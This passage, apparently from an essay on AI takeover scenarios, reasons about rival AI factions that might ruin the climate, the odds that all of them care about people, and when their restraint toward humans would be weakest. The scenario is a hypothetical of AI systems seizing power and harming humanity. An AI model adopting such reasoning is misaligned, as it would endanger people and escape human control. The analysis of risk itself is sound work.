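Some factions might care about people. But a single faction can heat the planet or darken the sky for everyone, so the outcome may depend on the most ruthless one. If each of five factions had an 85 per cent chance of caring slightly, as Greenblatt guessed for AI systems in general, and their attitudes were independent, the chance that all five cared would be 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent. The true chance could be much higher, since developers train AI systems in similar ways and the factions might well share attitudes.

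A faction that cared about people would also face the same kind of choice as the boards in Critch's story. If it expected a rival to ruin the climate anyway, holding back would save nobody and might lose it the war. It could still shelter some people, or fight the rival to prevent the damage.

These restraints would probably be weakest after the factions stopped needing human workers and before one of them won. Growth would be fast enough by then for a month's delay to matter, and the machines could repair most of the damage to themselves. Once one faction had won, Christiano's original calculation would apply again, and the winner could keep the survivors alive using almost none of its resources.
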